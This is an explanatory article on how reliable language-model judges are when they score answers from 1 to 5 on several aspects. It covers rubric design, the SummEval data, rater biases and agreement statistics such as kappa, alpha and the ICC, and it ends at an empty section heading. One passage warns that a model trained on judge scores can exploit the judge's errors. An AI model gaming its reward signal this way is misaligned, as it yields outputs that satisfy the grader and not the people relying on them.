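# How reliable are language-model judges that score answers from 1 to 5 on several aspects?

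## What does it mean for a language model to score an answer from 1 to 5 on several aspects?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have widely used such models to grade text as well as write it. They give the model grading instructions and an answer from a person or another model, and it returns scores. This practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), and the model that grades is the judge. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, which works badly when a question has many good answers. Human graders do better but cost more. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) put the cost of grading 1,600 news summaries by machine at about $3.20, and human grading at 10 to 20 times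 as much.

Many judges give each answer several scores, often from 1 to 5, with one score for each quality the testers care about. Papers call these qualities aspects, criteria, dimensions, traits or attributes, which all mean the same thing.

Researchers have adopted language-model judges faster than they have validated them. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) observe that there are no standards for designing a judge and that researchers typically choose the prompt, scale and model by intuition. They cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

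### One question and three answers

In an invented example, a company is testing three versions of a chatbot and asks each one why leaves change colour in autumn.

- **Answer A:** "As the days shorten, trees stop replacing chlorophyll, the green pigment that captures light. It breaks down, and yellow and orange carotenoids that were in the leaf all summer become visible. Maples and some other trees also make red anthocyanins in autumn."
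- **Answer B:** "The green pigment in the leaves breaks down in autumn. That lets other colours show."
- **Answer C:** "Autumn leaves are a wonderful sight. In New England the colour usually peaks in northern Vermont in late September or early October, and on the Connecticut coast some weeks later. Book early, because inns fill up at weekends."

The company cares about relevance, detail and clarity, so it writes instructions, called a rubric, that define these aspects and explain what each score means. The sentence that explains a single score is called a level description.

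| Score | Relevance | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Answers the question directly | Extensive | Easy to follow at first reading |
| 4 | Answers it, with small digressions | More than one would expect | Clear apart from a phrase or two |
| 3 | Touches on it but misses the core | Moderate | Needs some rereading |
| 2 | Mostly off topic | Less than one would expect | Hard to follow in several places |
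| 1 | Unrelated | Minimal | Incomprehensible |

The relevance column follows the level descriptions in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), and the detail column follows a five-step scale in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). The rubric then goes into a prompt, the text that the judge receives:

> You will see a question and one answer to it. Rate the answer on relevance, detail and clarity, each from 1 to 5, using the rubric. For detail, count specific information whether or not it bears on the question. Return only the three scores.
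>
> Rubric: [level descriptions]
>
> Question: [the question about leaves]
>
> Answer: [answer A, B or C]
>
> Relevance: __ Detail: __ Clarity: __

A judge might return these scores:

| Answer | Relevance | Detail | Clarity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.00 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.67 |

The means are close together, and a developer can't tell from them that answer C fails to answer the question while answer B only lacks detail. Separate scores for each aspect show the developer what to fix. Without the prompt's sentence about detail, a judge could reasonably decide that facts about Vermont don't count as detail, and answer C would then score low on two aspects for a single fault. Aspect scores can therefore rise and fall together simply because the definitions overlap.

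Published prompts have much the same parts. In the best-known template, from *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the coherence prompt describes the task, defines the aspect, lists evaluation steps, supplies the news article and its summary, and ends with a form that has one blank. It does not describe the five levels. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds those descriptions. In its version, a summary gets a 1 for coherence if it reads as "a heap of unrelated fragments". Other prompts are much simpler. One in *Judging the Judges* (2026) labels the scale from "very poor" to "excellent", supplies a list of criteria, and asks for one overall rating. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses terms from educational testing for this difference. A holistic rubric gives one overall score, while an analytic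 rubric gives a score for each aspect.

### Choices that the rubric leaves open

**Joint or separate scoring.** With the prompt about leaves, the model gives all three scores in one call, which is joint scoring. Under separate scoring, the company would make a separate call for each aspect of each answer, or nine calls for the three answers. The difference matters because a language model predicts each piece of text from everything before it, so in a joint call the relevance score can affect the detail score that follows.

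*Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* put the definitions of four aspects into a single prompt. A prompt in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) covers relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, each scored out of 10, and averages the five scores. G-Eval's prompts each cover one aspect, and Haldar and colleagues also made a separate call for each of four aspects of every summary. Rao and Callison-Burch built separate calls into their grading software to reduce the risk that a judge conflates the aspects. Even with separate calls, a generally good or bad impression can influence every score, because each call still contains the whole answer.

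**With or without a reference answer.** The company could add an expert's answer to the prompt for comparison. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a template with an answer that deserves a 5, followed by descriptions of all five levels. In *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) the scale itself, from 0 to 4, measures how well a response matches the reference. A reference can expose a factual error about pigments that the judge would otherwise miss. It also shifts the meaning of the score towards similarity with one particular good answer, and a different good answer may suffer. G-Eval does without references, and Autorubric makes them optional. (A reference answer is a different thing from the human reference, which is the human score, or the mean or median of several, with which researchers compare a judge's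 score.)

**Reasoning before or after the score.** The template of Yamauchi and colleagues requires written feedback first and a number at the end, so the model takes the feedback into account when it predicts the number. An explanation written after the score cannot influence it and can only justify it. The prompt in *Judging the Judges* allows no explanation. In G-Eval, the model first writes general evaluation steps for an aspect, such as identifying the article's main points and checking the summary against them. These steps then go into the prompt for the summaries, but the form accepts only a score. The choice is less clear-cut with recent models, because many of them reason internally before they produce visible output, and users can often set how much they reason.

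**One number or an expected score.** A language model does not hold a single score ready. For the blank after "Detail" it computes a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word, part of a word, or a digit), and so for each of the digits 1 to 5. The software can take the most likely digit, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. Liu and colleagues saw two drawbacks in taking a single digit. On some tasks one digit, such as 3, dominates, so that the scores hardly vary. And because models usually return whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals, many texts end up tied. G-Eval therefore multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

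score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose the judge scores answer B on detail and gives probabilities of 0.10 to a 1, 0.55 to a 2, 0.30 to a 3, 0.05 to a 4 and zero to a 5. The expected score is 0.10 + 1.10 + 0.90 + 0.20 = 2.30. Another short answer gets 0.35 for a 1, 0.60 for a 2 and 0.05 for a 3, so its expected score is 0.35 + 1.20 + 0.15 = 1.70. The most likely digit is 2 for both, so the usual method would report a tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that taking the most likely score maps different distributions to one number and discards the differences between them.

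Some providers hide the probabilities. GPT-4's were unavailable when Liu and colleagues ran their experiments, so they estimated them by asking for the score 20 times at temperature 1, where the software draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. If 20 draws for answer B gave two 1s, eleven 2s, six 3s and one 4, their mean would again be 2.30. Haldar and colleagues, who had direct access to their models, rescaled the probabilities of the five digits to sum to one, computed the expected score and rounded it to a whole number. Rounding produces ties again, though the result can still differ from the most likely digit. For example, probabilities of 0.4 for a 5 and 0.3 each for a 4 and a 3 give an expected score of 4.1, which rounds to 4.

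An expected score treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which no rubric guarantees. An expected score of 3 may also come from a judge that puts all its probability on 3 or from one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that when the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities often concentrate on one score, and the expected score is then nearly the same as the most likely one.

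### SummEval, the common test bed

To check a judge, researchers need texts that people have already scored on the same aspects. Much of the evidence comes from one such collection, which Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, built from 100 news articles in the CNN/DailyMail dataset. Sixteen summarization systems each summarized every article, which gives 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

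- **Coherence:** whether the sentences build on one another and form an organized whole.
- **Consistency:** whether the article supports every statement in the summary. (This is factual accuracy, and has nothing to do with whether a judge repeats its own scores.)
- **Fluency:** whether the individual sentences are well formed.
- **Relevance:** whether the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest.

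Eight people rated each summary, producing 12,800 sets of ratings, or 51,200 individual scores. The crowd workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks. Two of the three experts had written conference papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. The experts worked in two rounds. In the second, they could see each other's scores and re-examined any of their own that differed from another expert's by more than two points. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure could pull scores towards the first-round average, so the three experts' scores are not fully independent.

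In one record, the article reports that the former footballer Paul Merson mocked Andros Townsend, who had come on as a substitute with seven minutes left of a 0-0 draw. The machine-written summary says that Merson himself came on, and then credits Townsend with a goal in the 89th minute. Haldar and colleagues report that all three experts gave the summary a 1 for consistency. They gave it 2, 1 and 1 for coherence, 2, 1 and 2 for relevance, and 4, 2 and 3 for fluency, so even experts can differ by two points on the same text. The G-Eval paper's illustration uses the same article and a summary that opens with the same words, and the judge's expected score for coherence is 2.59.

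The collection's systems date from 2017 to 2019 and make errors that current models rarely make. The scores are also lopsided. Haldar and colleagues found that the median expert score for fluency was 5 on 86% of the summaries, which leaves little variation for a judge to match.

### Where the scores go

Aspect scores now inform decisions well beyond summarization research. They help rank models in benchmarks such as BiGGen-Bench, which Yamauchi and colleagues used and which covers nine kinds of task with criteria written by hand. For product testing, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* scores answers about a given passage on relevance, completeness and grounding in the passage. Rao and Callison-Burch assembled 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with graded labels for satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes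 student essays with separate five-level scales for grammar and cohesion. Safety researchers also use judges. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model scores responses from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherency, and the reported figure is an expected score.

A judge's errors matter most when its scores are used for training. *Judging the Judges* uses the rating from 1 to 5 as a reward, the signal that training pushes a model to increase. The trained model can then exploit any systematic error in the judge. Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model trained on such scores may overfit to the judge's criteria and drift from the real ones.

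### How the scores can fail

Suppose careful human raters also give answers A, B and C the nine scores in the table, so those scores are the human reference. A judge's scores may differ from them without any pattern. For example, it may score answer B's detail 2 on one run and 3 on the next, which is poor self-consistency. Two judges may differ from each other (poor inter-judge agreement), or both may differ from the human raters. Other failures follow a pattern, as these invented judges show. Each cell lists the scores for relevance, detail and clarity, in that order.

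| Answer | Human reference | Judge with halo | Lenient judge | Judge with compressed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| B | 5, 2, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 3, 5 | 4, 3, 4 |
| C | 2, 4, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.56 | 3.78 |

Psychologists described these patterns in human raters a century before language models were used as judges. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the history. In 1920 Edward Thorndike described halo, a rater's tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, which makes the ratings of supposedly different qualities rise and fall together. Two years later Kingsbury described raters who score everyone high or everyone low, and raters who are afraid to make distinctions. The term "lenient" for the high scorers seems to date from Kneeland in 1929, and "severe" for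 the low scorers from Ford in 1931.

**Halo** is the part of the correlation between aspect scores that comes from the scorer's overall impression rather than from the text. Some correlation is warranted, because good answers are often good in several ways. The judge with halo in the table has the right mean, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem. In SummEval, human scorers rated a summary that was accurate but garbled, with the phrase "camera camera camera" in it. Experts gave it mean scores of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers' view of overall quality biased their scores on the separate aspects.

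**Leniency** is a scorer's steady tendency to score above the human reference, and **severity** is a steady tendency to score below it. Leniency results in **score inflation**, which means that scores are higher than the rubric or the human reference warrants. In the studies that Saal and colleagues reviewed, the most common test compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. They objected that this assumes average performance is at the midpoint, even though employers try to hire people who perform well. The same objection applies to chatbots, since a mean of 4.5 is inflated only if their answers deserve lower scores.

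**Score compression** is the use of only part of the scale, so that good and bad texts get similar scores. Psychologists call it restriction of range. The scores can cluster anywhere on the scale, and Saal and colleagues distinguish this from central tendency, which is clustering around the midpoint. Leniency can cause compression because scores can't go above 5. The lenient judge in the table gives answer A a 5 for everything, which hides the difference between its relevance and its detail. The prompt can also contribute. For example, the prompt in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* includes both a requirement to use the full range from 0 to 10 and a statement that most responses should fall between 6.0 and 8.9.

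## How is agreement between two sets of scores measured?

Random error, leniency, compression and halo affect a table of scores in different ways, and no single statistic detects all of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, groups raw agreement, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, the intraclass correlation and Gwet's AC1 under the heading "reliability". These statistics measure different things, and the same judge can get 0 on one and 1 on another.

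### A judge that is always one point too high

Suppose a human scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 for detail, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Exact agreement, the share of answers with identical scores, is 0% in this example. It is easy to understand, but it treats a difference of one point like a difference of four. Many papers therefore add adjacent agreement, the share of answers on which the scores differ by at most one point, which is 100% here. On a short scale, adjacent agreement can be high by chance. Two scorers who pick numbers from 1 to 5 at random, each with equal probability, come within one point of each other 52% of the time. The two measures can also differ widely in practice. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash score their synthetic chatbot conversations on four graded aspects. Depending on the aspect, it matched the reference label exactly on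 38% to 58% of the items and came within one level on 85% to 93%.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With h for a human score, j for the judge's score of the same answer, and bars for the means:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(j − j̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(j − j̄)²]

In the example, Pearson's r is 1. Adding a constant to all the judge's scores or multiplying them by a positive number leaves r unchanged, so r doesn't detect leniency or uniform compression of the scores. For example, human scores of 1, 3 and 5 and judge scores of 3, 4 and 5 also correlate perfectly.

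Rank correlations use only the order of the scores. Spearman's correlation replaces each score by its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. Kendall's tau is the number of answer pairs that the two scorers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Scores from 1 to 5 produce many ties, and a variant called tau-b corrects for them. Both correlations are 1 in the example, but their values are not interchangeable. If the judge had given 2, 1, 4 and 3, Spearman's correlation would be 0.60 and Kendall's tau 0.33.

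Cohen's kappa compares the observed exact agreement, p(o), with the agreement that chance would produce, p(e):

κ = [p(o) − p(e)] / [1 − p(e)]

Chance has a specific meaning in this formula. It is the agreement to expect if both scorers kept their own mix of scores but dealt them out to the answers at random. In the example p(e) is 3/16, and kappa is −0.23, which is worse than chance. This ordinary version also ignores the size of a disagreement. Quadratically weighted kappa counts each disagreement by its squared distance, so that a miss by two points weighs four times as much as a miss by one:

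weighted κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between paired scores) / (mean squared difference between every human score and every judge score)

The paired scores all differ by 1, so the numerator is 1. The sixteen combinations of a human score with a judge score have a mean squared difference of 3.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. The constant shift lowers weighted kappa much less than it would lower ordinary kappa, because the judge still separates weak answers from strong ones.

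Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form. As Yamauchi and colleagues define it, it is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

α = 1 − D(o) / D(e)

Interval alpha treats the steps between scores as equal and again measures disagreement by the squared difference. D(o) is 1. D(e) is the average squared difference over every possible pair of the eight scores, regardless of who gave them, which is 24/7, or 3.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/3.43, or 0.71. Yamauchi and colleagues prefer alpha to correlations and Cohen's kappa because it handles different kinds of scale and missing scores. It also accepts any number of scorers. Nominal alpha, which counts any difference as a full disagreement, is −0.12 for the same eight scores, so readers can't interpret a reported "alpha" unless the paper names the version.

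The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between texts. It comes in several versions, and two choices separate them. One is whether a steady difference in severity counts as an error:

consistency ICC = V(texts) / [V(texts) + V(error)]

absolute-agreement ICC = V(texts) / [V(texts) + V(scorers) + V(error)]

V(texts) is the variance between texts, V(scorers) is the variance between the scorers' average levels, and V(error) is the remaining variance. In the example, V(texts) is 1.67, V(scorers) is 0.50 and V(error) is zero, because the judge scores every text higher than the human by the same amount. The consistency ICC is therefore 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.67/2.17, or 0.77. Unlike Pearson's r, the consistency ICC falls when one scorer uses a narrower range of scores than the other. For human scores of 1, 3 and 5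 and judge scores of 3, 4 and 5, it is 0.80, although r is 1.

The other choice is whether the ICC describes one scorer or the mean of several. Averaging cancels some of the error, so the mean of k scorers is more reliable than one of them:

ICC for the mean of k scorers = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

In the example, the formula turns 0.77 into 0.87. The higher figure describes the average of the human's score and the judge's score. A company that wants to replace the human with the judge needs the figure for a single scorer, 0.77.

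The ICC is higher when it is calculated for the mean of several human raters than for a single rater. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 essays on a 100-point rubric. The ICC for absolute agreement on the total score was 0.605 for one reader and 0.821 for the mean of three. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings had ICCs of 0.492 to 0.545. By the Spearman-Brown formula, means of three such ratings would have ICCs of 0.74 to 0.78. Papers use codes for the versions of the ICC that are easy to mix up. ICC(A,1) and ICC(2,1) stand for absolute agreement of a single scorer, ICC(C,1) and ICC(3,1) stand for consistency of a single scorer, and a k or a larger number in place of the 1 means an average.

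Part of the spread between 0.71 and 0.77 arises because there are only four answers. If the same pattern continued over thousands of answers, weighted kappa and the absolute-agreement ICC would both be 0.71, and interval alpha would be 0.67.

Each of these three figures combines different kinds of error in one number. The next table adds two invented judges who score the same four answers. The human's scores for these answers are always 1, 2, 3 and 4.

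| Statistic | Judge gives 2, 3, 4, 5 | Judge gives 2, 1, 4, 3 | Judge gives 2, 2, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference from the human | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Interval alpha | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Alpha is 0.71 both for the judge that scores one point too high and for the judge that never gives a 1 or a 5. A developer can correct the first judge's scores by subtracting a point, but can't recover the difference between a 1 and a 2 when the second judge gives both answers a 2. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a similar limit with real judges, for which Pearson's correlation, kappa and alpha showed broadly the same patterns and gave little insight into why judges and humans disagreed.

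### When nearly every score is a 5

Modern chatbots often write clearly, so most answers may deserve the top score on an aspect such as clarity. Suppose a human and a judge each score the same 100 answers, both giving 90 of them a 5 and the other 10 a 4, and 82 answers get a 5 from both.

| | Judge gives 5 | Judge gives 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human gives 5** | 82 | 8 |
| **Human gives 4** | 8 | 2 |

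Exact agreement is 84%. But two scorers who each gave 5s at random to 90% of the answers and 4s to the rest would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. Weighting disagreements by their size doesn't change kappa here, because they are all one point.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, or the prevalence problem, because it appears when one score is very common. Kappa is low here because the judge found only two of the ten answers the human marked down, and random scoring would have found one. The data therefore contain very little evidence that the judge can tell a 4 from a 5.

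Gwet's AC1 starts from a different idea of chance. It assumes that scorers agree by luck only on answers where they guess, and it treats a heavy concentration on one score as a sign that they seldom guess. With π(k) for the average share of score k across the two scorers and K for the number of possible scores:

AC1 = [p(o) − p(g)] / [1 − p(g)], where p(g) = Σ π(k) × [1 − π(k)] / (K − 1)

As the share of answers given the same score approaches 100%, chance agreement rises towards 1 in kappa but falls towards 0 in AC1. For the 100 answers, AC1's chance agreement, p(g), is 0.18 if only the two scores in use count as possible, which gives an AC1 of 0.80. If all five scores count, AC1 is 0.83. AC1 ignores the size of disagreements, but a weighted version, AC2, takes it into account.

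AC1 also has a weakness, because it can be high for a judge that doesn't distinguish between answers at all. A judge that gave each of the same answers a 5 would match the human on 90% of them. Its kappa would be 0, but its AC1 would be 0.89, higher than for the judge that found two of the weaker answers. AC1 is therefore suited to measuring how often two scorers differ, and kappa to measuring whether the judge can pick out the exceptions.

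Real studies run into this problem regularly:

- In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated extracts from court decisions. On the form of the summary they agreed exactly 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart, yet linearly and quadratically weighted kappa were both −0.11. On another aspect both gave a 5 to every item, and the statistics that depend on variance were undefined.
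- *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports 99.0% agreement and a mean kappa of 0.17 among three experts on a label that applied to 99.3% of the cases. The paper uses AC1 as its main measure for this reason.
- In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch found 93.1% accuracy and a kappa of 0.000 on one criterion for chemistry answers. Almost all the students met it, so a judge that always answered "met" would have done as well.
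- In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge gave the same score to all 15 machine-written solutions on some aspects. A Pearson correlation does not exist for a constant.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its test sets are skewed by design, and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK instead. For two categories, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) is 2 × p(o) − 1, which is raw agreement, p(o), on another scale. The choice of measure can change a conclusion. *Privacy Washing* (2026) had three judges look for contradictions in two collections of privacy policies. Fleiss' kappa, an extension of kappa to several scorers, was 0.48 on the first collection and 0.57 on the second, while PABAK was 0.78 and 0.75. The judges therefore agreed more on the second collection by Fleiss' kappa, but more on the first by PABAK. *LLM Judges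 Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends publishing raw and chance-corrected agreement together. This is sensible if the distribution of scores is published too, because without it a reader can't tell a poor judge from a test set whose items barely differ.

Raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, are comparable only if they cover the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where humans choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. They found raw agreement of about 85% but a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to the chance correction. For chance alone to explain the gap, chance agreement would have to be 71%. But they describe the three verdicts as balanced, which implies chance agreement of about a third and a kappa near 0.78. Their raw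 figure leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie, which probably explains much of the difference.

### The human score on the other side

A judge's agreement with people depends on how many people's scores are averaged into the human reference. The mean of several raters' scores is easier to match than one rater's score, because individual errors partly cancel.

A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If scorers' errors are independent, the correlation between two sets of scores is about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If human raters each have a reliability of 0.50, close to that of the single ratings in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, one rater correlates with another at 0.50, and the mean of three raters has a reliability of 0.75. A judge as error-prone as one human correlates with that mean at √(0.50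 × 0.75), or 0.61. A paper that compared the judge's 0.61 with the humans' 0.50 would make the judge look better than a person, although the two are equally reliable.

The formula also implies that a judge that made no errors would correlate at only 0.71 with one such rater and at 0.87 with the mean of three. A low correlation may therefore reflect noisy human scores.

The remedy is to compare the judge and the humans with the same target. With four raters, for example, researchers can leave each one out in turn and compare both that person and the judge with the mean of the other three. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) instead compares only individual scorers. It computes kappa between the judge and each of three annotators, then compares the average with 0.801, the average kappa among the humans. *Tiny Moves* (2026) reports alpha between the two humans, between each human and the judge, and between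 the judge and a strict consensus that counts an error only if both humans flagged it. Readers can then see whether the judge agrees with each human or only on cases where the humans agree.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, compared their judge with a whole panel of annotators. Paid annotators graded how useful documents were for a search query. The judge's calibrated scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.792 with the annotators' mean grades, compared with 0.773 for a second, independent panel. This supports the claim that the judge did as well as a panel on this task.

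SummEval's experts reached their final agreement of 0.71 only after seeing each other's scores, so that figure is too high a baseline for a judge that scores independently.

### Single answers, totals and rankings

The value of an agreement statistic also depends on whether each item is an answer's mean score or a single aspect score. The judge with halo from the first section gave each answer the same score on all three aspects: 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. Its means put the answers in the same order as the human means and correlate with them at exactly 1. Across the nine aspect scores, which a developer would use to decide what to fix, the correlation is 0.24 and only one score matches.

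Park and Han found a similar contrast among human readers. The mean of their three readers' scores had an ICC of 0.821 for the total, but 0.405 for creative content and 0.231 for natural Korean phrasing. Agreement on the total was higher partly because the sample included both student essays and machine-written ones, which scored 18.35 points higher on average. Readers who notice that gap will agree fairly well on totals even if they disagree about the phrasing.

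Judges agree even more easily on rankings of systems, because each system's mean covers many answers and random errors cancel. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade three research assistants on 65 questions. Both judges put the three systems in the same overall order, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because two random orderings of three systems match one time in six. On single criteria, the judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. On single questions, they agreed on the full order of the systems only 15 times out of 65 (23%), compared with about 17% expected by chance.

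Agreement within a question can also differ from agreement across questions. Schmidt and colleagues used a judge that first compared documents for the same query. They then calibrated the scores to a common scale across queries, without changing the order of documents within any query. Before calibration, the judge's average score for each query correlated with the annotators' average grade at 0.538, and afterwards at 0.795. The uncalibrated scores were just as good for choosing among documents for one query, but much worse for identifying which queries had good documents.

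Researchers who score several aspects must also decide whether to pool them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give an example with two yes-or-no criteria. Answers meet one of them 80% of the time, and the judge's kappa on it is 0.9. They meet the other 5% of the time, and kappa is 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa near 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. With scores from 1 to 5, pooling has a further drawback. If fluency scores are generally high and relevance scores generally low, a judge gets credit for reproducing that difference even if it can't tell a fluent text from a clumsy one. Separate figures for each aspect avoid this. (Whether the aspects themselves overlap is another matter, which needs its own measures.)

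### How high is high enough?

The usual thresholds for alpha come from Klaus Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*, which advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. For the ICC, many papers follow a 2016 guideline by Koo and Li, which calls values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. A 1994 scheme by Cicchetti calls an ICC good from 0.60 and excellent from 0.75. The generous judge's ICC of 0.77 is therefore good under Koo and Li's guideline but excellent under Cicchetti's.

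Kappa has a similar problem. Landis and Koch labelled values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" in 1977 and called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary". Recent papers apply different labels to nearly the same number:

- *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a weighted kappa of 0.63 as an example of "substantial agreement".
- Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, call the agreement between two judges moderate, with a kappa of 0.65, an alpha of 0.63 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60.
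- *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 and places it below a threshold of 0.70 for substantial agreement.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how much the texts vary in quality. The same judge may have a strong ICC on a varied set of texts and a weak one on a narrow set. Suppose the scorers' differences and errors contribute a variance of 0.5. If the variance between texts is 1.67, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. If a developer then tests only good answers, and their variance is 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.33 even though the scorers are as accurate as before.

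Estimates of agreement from small samples are more uncertain, which a single label such as "good" does not show. Koo and Li advise applying their bands to the 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data. For one reader's total score, Park and Han report an interval of 0.408 to 0.768, which spans the bands from poor to good.

A judge that passes an agreement threshold is not necessarily safe for a particular use. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives an example in which a researcher uses a judge to compare the quality of discussion in four units that do not really differ. The judge's scores have a weighted kappa of 0.66 and a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with human scores, yet an analysis of the raw judge scores finds a false difference in every repeated draw of the human-scored sample. Prediction-powered inference, which uses a small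 set of human scores to estimate and correct the judge's bias, removes the false result. An agreement coefficient averages over all the texts, so it can't show whether the judge's errors favour one of the groups being compared.

The consequences of an error are a better guide to how much agreement a judge needs than any of these labels. A judge that sorts drafts for a human editor can be useful with an alpha of 0.6, while a judge whose scores decide a student's grade may need more than 0.8.

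### What to publish

In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch examined how 24 papers on language-model judges reported agreement. The choice of statistic generally depended on the type of score, but the papers rarely stated how they had treated ties, invalid outputs and refusals to judge. The resulting eleven-point checklist begins with the type of scale, because the right statistic depends on it. For scores from 1 to 5, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend weighted kappa or another coefficient that accounts for the order of the scores.

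Much of the paper concerns yes-or-no judgments, for which Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's (tau-b) coefficients are always equal. They are also equal for 1-to-5 scores when only two of the levels are used. In the example with 100 answers, all three are 0.11. Kappa is also 0.11 because the human and the judge gave 5s equally often. A paper that listed all four would give no more evidence of agreement than a paper that listed one.

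Several other points on the checklist carry over to aspect scores:

- **The full table of human scores against judge scores.** A coefficient such as kappa stays the same if the human and the judge swap places, so it can't reveal whether the judge is lenient or severe. The table can, and readers can compute any other statistic from it.
- **Aspects without variation.** If everyone gives a 5, the paper should say so and mark the coefficient as not available. Dropping the aspect or entering a zero would mislead.
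- **Missing scores.** A kappa of 0.7 from a judge that declined to score 40% of the answers is not comparable with a kappa of 0.7 from one that declined 5%.
- **The level of analysis.** The paper should state whether the figure covers single aspects, pooled aspects or whole answers.

A useful minimum to report for each aspect would be that table, the mean difference between judge and human scores, the rates of exact and adjacent agreement, and one coefficient with its version named, such as quadratically weighted kappa, interval alpha or ICC(A,1). The same coefficient for one human against another belongs beside it.

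The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and recalculates the statistic each time. Rao and Callison-Burch advise drawing whole answers, with all their aspect scores, because one misreading can affect every score the judge gives an answer. Treating 100 answers with three aspects as 300 independent observations will usually produce intervals that are too narrow.

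## Does a judge give the same score when only the run, the wording or the scale changes?

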